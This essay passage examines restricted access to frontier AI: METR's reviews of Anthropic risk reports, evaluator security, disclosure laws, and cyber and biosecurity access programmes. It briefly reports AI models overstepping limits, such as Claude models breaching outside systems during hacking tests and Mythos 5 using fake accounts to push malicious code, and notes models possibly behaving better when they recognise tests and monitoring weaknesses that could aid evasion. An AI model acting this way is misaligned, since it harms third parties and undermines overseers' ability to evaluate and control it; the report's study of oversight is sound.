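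A helpful-only model is also unsuitable for some tests. Evaluators can use it to learn what a criminal could get out of the model with every safeguard gone, but it may behave quite differently from the version people use. Evaluators have to test the version people use to learn whether it deceives them or resists instructions.

Even then, the model may behave well because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because Anthropic had improved their training or because the models were more aware of being evaluated.

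### The risks of letting evaluators in

An evaluator with a helpful-only model has access to a system that its developer considers too dangerous to sell. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops in late 2025 on how to secure this kind of access. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on 39 experts, some from AI companies.

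Its main product is a matrix that rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six kinds of access. The kinds of access range from sending the model questions to seeing its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks include theft of the model, rebuilding its abilities from what the evaluator learns, stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and accounts that stay open after the work ends.

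Hurel and colleagues suggest controls for each risk and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them. Most of the controls are ordinary security practices, such as giving people only the access they need and setting a date when it ends. The severity ratings are based on expert judgement, not counts of past leaks. Google supported the project. The paper doesn't cover access by government regulators.

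Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Passwords and locked rooms can't prevent this because the knowledge is in the evaluator's head, as it is with a company's own researchers.

The best-documented harm so far came from the tests themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without the hacking safeguards that protect released versions, as is normal in such tests.

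Government testers have made mistakes too. During an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum. These cases suggest that anyone testing an unmitigated model needs a secure place to do it, which a small nonprofit or university group may not have. They don't mean that outsiders shouldn't run such tests, since OpenAI's own staff were running the ones that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

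### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's accounts of the risks from Anthropic's models several times, so its reviews show in unusual detail how restricted disclosure works. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

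In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) later reviewed this argument with extra material. It found that the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other tests, including its own, had since shown that the model couldn't do such research.

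METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company's argument didn't support it. The second finding was more useful, and a headline reporting only the agreement would have left it out.

#### The October review

In its next *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring appear only in the unredacted version. A reasonable safety argument for withholding these details is that they would help any person or model trying to avoid detection.

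METR's staff read the internal version. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

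That is the strongest evidence here that the public can learn something useful from restricted disclosure. Readers of the public report could not have discovered that it made the monitoring look better than it was. They still can't judge by how much, because the examples remain private.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low also matters. Risk that is low because the models aren't very capable could rise with the next release, whereas Anthropic's safeguards, if they are the reason, may keep it low as the models improve.

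Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They could assess whether the report's argument held together, but they couldn't inspect the monitoring system or look for failures the company had left out.

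A company can also leave things out because it doesn't know about them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic failed to notice this for most of a year, then disclosed it in the August report. A reviewer reading an earlier internal report would have found no mention of it.

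The search for the hacking incidents went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases. It did not discover until August that it had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case. It found the gap while gathering material to show METR, before METR had read any of it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

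#### More access, more redaction

METR got much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

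The public learned METR's conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could speed up other AI developers.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is a calculation from benchmark scores, which gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR did the analysis, and 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Readers with only these numbers can't reliably tell whether the acceleration was slight or dramatic.

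METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public August report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

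The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and the uncertainty was important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

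On 15 October, during METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company announced new terms for a team of six METR staff. They would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes what the company can still control.

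| | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published 20 October | The internal risk report | Could block the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Research-speed study, published 5 November | Internal data and staff, for 11 weeks | Could redact anything not already public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
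| Terms announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; redactions only in categories set in advance | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

The permitted categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could interpret the last category broadly, so METR's right to object in public is probably more valuable than the list.

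METR also publishes a statement with each review on whether important evidence is missing, and the November study has a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. This safeguard is modest, but it works across companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

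### What the law requires

Evaluators such as METR see what a company agrees to show them. Some laws now give governments a right to certain information without the company's consent, though these laws also protect a good deal of secrecy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators could examine it after a disaster.

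Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a public-records request. The state can use them to learn about models that nobody outside the company can use, but the company writes them itself. SB 53 doesn't require an independent evaluation, and a developer has to disclose only how much it used outside evaluators.

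New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice gives the regulator more information than either state does. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish shorter versions if these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out of these any commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

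The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's main advantage over a private evaluator is that a company can't end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings. Confidentiality rules bind the Commission's staff too, so Europeans may know that their regulator has seen the evidence without learning what it concluded.

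### When the test is secret too

In August 2026 the White House went further towards secrecy with an unpublished framework for testing models before release. The public can't tell which dangers the testers are supposed to look for or what result would count as failure, whereas in METR's reviews people can at least read the question METR asked and how confident it was in the answer.

There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since questions about weapons can be hazardous in themselves and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. A government could still publish the rules, as an examination board publishes its syllabus and pass mark before an exam. It could announce which dangers it tests for, how long the testers get, whether they use a helpful-only model, and who can overrule them.

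The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June shows why the rules matter. Officials acted on a jailbreak report from Amazon that the public couldn't read, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the government had overreacted. If there had been a published standard, outsiders could have asked whether the jailbreak met it, though that wouldn't have settled whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

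Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The public can better judge how much this pledge is worth if it knows what the evaluations involve.

### Whether to trust the checker

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't examine people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

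The last point seems the most important. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that METR's new terms included no veto. That change addresses part of the objection, but METR's access still depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to make.

METR's record is better than this criticism would predict. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while the company still had the right to block the review, and Anthropic let the criticism stand. But METR agreed with Anthropic in its May, October and November reviews that the risk was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to keep running.

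A right of veto would matter most in that situation and when a company uses several evaluators. If three evaluators work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, there is a 78% chance that at least one will miss it. A company that could block the other reviews could then publish a genuine clean report. Evaluators can guard against this by announcing each project when it begins, so that people can notice if no report follows.

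The shortage of staff is harder to fix. Anthropic needed Claude to review the 9.2 million records that its first scan had flagged, and no small outside team could read them unaided. Evaluators will also need AI tools, preferably not only those of the company they are checking. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team with the same access could repeat METR's work on the redacted evidence, so the public would not have to rely as much on any one organisation's word.

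Redactions can also be temporary. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers, but even a method that halves the cost of training equals only about eight months of progress at the historical rate. Anthropic could publish that kind of evidence after a year or two with little loss, and describe monitoring failures once it had fixed them. People could then compare METR's judgement with the material it was based on and decide how far to trust its next judgement.

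## Giving defenders and scientists restricted access

Evaluators need access to a dangerous model to judge it, but other people need one to do their jobs. A security team can use a model skilled at hacking to find flaws in its own software, and a biologist can use data about dangerous proteins to improve the checks on DNA orders. A few evaluators may be enough to test a model, but millions of organisations have software to defend, so a programme for defenders has to admit far more people or leave most of them out.

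### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had no plans to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It instead gave the model to eleven partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

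The partners could use the model to search code for flaws, test programs without seeing their source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. In its first weeks, Mythos Preview found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic chose the partners itself. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, and for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the new partners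 reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission, with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly had not used it for cyberattacks.

### Applying for access

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger program that accepts applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access to Mythos 5.1 and newer models, with fewer of the safeguards that block hacking.

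| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of expertise, background checks on staff, controlled devices | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
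| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | All of this, plus an account of what the tier below doesn't allow | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Its safeguards against biological misuse stay on. By default, it also keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse.

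Members can normally work only on their own organisation's systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may not send requests to the model or see its raw output. Without this rule, one approved firm could resell access to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wants to admit people by clear criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time.

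Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's short list of about 40 organisations. Most of the people OpenAI admitted got existing models that blocked less security work. The difference from Anthropic was smaller at OpenAI's highest tier, which started with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. Only that tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to help analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict customers whose use it couldn't see, such as those whose data it had agreed not to keep.

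By May the programme covered GPT-5.5. Verified defenders could use the model to examine malware or check that a fix worked, but OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide inside a system or attack someone else's computers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people who test defences by attacking them with permission. OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. From June, individuals using the most permissive models needed stronger account protection, since anyone who steals a vetted user's account gets the same access.

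In August OpenAI offered defenders two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave them its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the outer safeguards against hacking, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained version. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that ordinary Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the outer safeguards barely changed the answer rate, which suggests that the refusals came from the model's training. A company that relaxes only its filters may therefore be giving defenders much less than it seems.

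### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing has found many flaws, but it is harder to tell how many have been fixed. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners found the first 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

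Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count. These were the figures on 2 November, from the dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
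| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

A week later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gave a lower figure of 217 fixes. VulnCheck also calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws since early September but only 15 fixes.

Both totals come from Anthropic's data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number seems the better measure of repairs, and by that count maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Comparing either number with all 37,966 possible flaws makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers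 can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

Neither number includes repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products, as KIberblick also points out, so both leave out much of the vetted partners' work. They are better evidence of how quickly maintainers can handle a large number of reports than of whether restricted access helps companies that can repair their own code.

The main shortage is of people to check reports and write repairs. In May, when a serious flaw was taking two weeks to patch on average, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has since sent more of the work to maintainers, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to them without an independent check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the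 widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Of those, nineteen weren't security flaws and six were minor ones.

That can be reconciled with Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for findings that turn out to be real, because the figure applies only to the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't plan to fix.

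VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't neutral about a rival source of that information, though its individual figures match Anthropic's.

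Results from a model anyone could buy complicate the case for restricted access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product in May, business customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code. The flaws may also have been easier than the ones Mythos Preview can find. Even so, having staff who can make repairs seems to matter at least as much as having the strongest model.

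Anthropic has a growing list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker. For each one it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed its account. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

### Redesigned proteins and the IBBIS tiers

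Biologists had already tried sharing a dangerous result through tiered access. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for the genes of toxins and dangerous pathogens. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this software would also catch AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The Microsoft-led team used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 versions of 72 proteins, and found that the screening tools could not reliably detect them.

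The researchers had the tools improved before they published. Microsoft's first technical report on the problem dates from October 2023, and the paper appeared in *Science* almost two years later. In between, the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to develop updates. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. The remaining 3% is a real gap, but nobody knows how many of those proteins would have been harmful, because the team worked only on computers and never made them.

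The paper describes the findings openly. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, which sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do. The lowest tier holds low-risk summaries, the next holds sensitive technical data, and the highest holds the software itself. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS with their name, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause.

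The plan includes ways to release material once the risk has fallen and to hand it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft set up an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the programme is, to the company's knowledge, the first tiered-access system for hazardous information that a leading journal has formally endorsed.

The arrangement has the same weakness as Google's withholding of its quantum circuits. The paper reports that the redesign worked, and the design software is public, so a skilled team could try to repeat the study without asking IBBIS. Tiered access leaves a would-be attacker with more work than full publication would, but most of the protection comes from the improved screening.

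Developers now restrict some biological models in the same way. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, recommends matching access to each tool's risk. It argues that a controlled system also makes it possible to oversee how people use the tools. In April, OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to "qualified customers", according to Ostrovsky's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026). Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cybersecurity program, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

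### AlphaFold 3

The safety and business reasons for withholding a model were harder to separate with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and the weights. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a fixed list of small molecules.

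More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that others couldn't check the results properly and that *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. The journal's editor said biosecurity was one of the things it weighs in such decisions. Isomorphic Labs was also using the model to develop drugs, so the companies had an obvious reason to keep it from competitors.

DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 to academics within six months, and did so in November 2024. It published the code for non-commercial use and let academic researchers apply for the weights, which it grants at its own discretion. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's predictions to train a similar one, and companies still can't get the weights at all. But other developers had already begun to release their own versions, and within days a team at MIT published Boltz-1,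 which anyone could use commercially. The conditions on AlphaFold 3's weights therefore did little to restrict the capability itself.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for.

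That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government would find a way to give those details to people who needed them, such as health officials tracking the virus. Both journals were willing to consider leaving the details out if there was a system for sharing them this way.

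Nobody managed to set up a system for restricted access. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it couldn't be done quickly. They would have had to decide who would hold the details, who qualified to see them, and how to keep them secret once laboratories in many countries had copies. American public-records law and export controls complicated this further. The experts preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and voted to support publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

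IBBIS had several advantages over the officials of 2012. It had been set up to work on this kind of problem, and the researchers brought it in before publication, whereas the officials were brought in after two journals already had the papers. The makers of screening software, who had the most urgent need, were few and already had the updates. For bird flu, the people who needed to know included health officials in every country where the virus was spreading.

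### How the restrictions compare

| Case | Who decides | Who can't get access | What limits onward sharing | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | People who can't prove their identity or security work | Anthropic hosts the model, keeps records and limits service to clients | No date |
| OpenAI's cyber programme | OpenAI, partly through automated checks | People who can't verify who they are or that their work is defensive | OpenAI hosts the model and monitors use | No date, but OpenAI expects access to widen |
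| IBBIS tiers | A committee of biosecurity experts | People without a relevant research purpose | Signed agreements | When the risk has fallen enough |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Google DeepMind | Companies | Licence terms | No date |
| Bird flu details, as proposed | Never settled | Never settled | Never settled | Full publication within about six months |

Limits on onward sharing, the third column of conditions, largely determine how many people each scheme can admit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved user has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of leaking or misusing what they were given. With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 10%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. A host can close an offender's account, but nobody can recall leaked files. OpenAI can therefore let in thousands of people and accept some failures, while IBBIS has to stay selective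 about its most dangerous material. Z.AI's partners had early access to a model whose weights were about to become public, so a leak would have released them only days early.

How far outsiders can trust an access decision depends partly on who makes it. IBBIS doesn't sell the data it guards, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from the people they approve and may compete with some they refuse. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like it. Six months later, Anthropic was still deciding whom to admit, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

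An end date for restrictions is easiest to set when the danger fades over time. A description of a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once people have installed the patch, so a 90-day limit can work. Instructions for making a virus more contagious stay dangerous, so restrictions on them would need to last for decades.

### Small organisations and poorer countries

The main complaint about these programmes is that they protect the organisations that are already best protected. Axios called the two companies cybersecurity's "kingmakers", because security firms with access may be able to build products that firms without it can't match. Attackers can target the organisations that were left out, such as a small hospital with no security team.

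Anthropic's focus on attacks that could affect more than 100 million people makes sense if it can help only 200 organisations. But this focus favours large suppliers and large countries. In a country of 10 million people, an attack on the whole national health service would directly affect only a tenth of the 100 million.

One reply is that most people run the same software, so if Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a clinic in Malawi gets the fix for free. This is a good argument for starting with the biggest suppliers, but the clinic still has to install the update, and those fixes don't help with locally written software that no partner has examined.

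The companies have also made it easier for small applicants to get access. An independent researcher can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier with a government identity document and, if asked, a live selfie. A small testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, some of it for patching. This addresses the shortage of repairs more directly than wider access would, although the credits cover model use and don't pay maintainers for their time. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and Cisco build its models into their security products, so a small business can benefit without being vetted if it can afford the product.

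These measures help small organisations in rich countries more than those in poorer countries. Professional certificates, managed devices and background checks cost money, and a firm in a country with patchy public records may struggle to prove that it exists. Foreign defenders' access also depends on the US government. In June, ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing to more countries, US export controls shut foreign nationals out of Mythos 5.

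Governments faced the same problem with bird flu. Indonesia stopped sharing its virus samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the World Health Organization's members agreed that countries supplying viruses should share in the benefits. The virus Fouchier's team altered came from Indonesia, which had the most human deaths from the disease. An approved list drawn up in Washington could therefore have denied Indonesia the details of research on its own sample.

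Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their choices about access easier to judge by publishing how many applicants they accept and refuse in each country, and how long small applicants wait. They could do this without revealing anything that helps an attacker.
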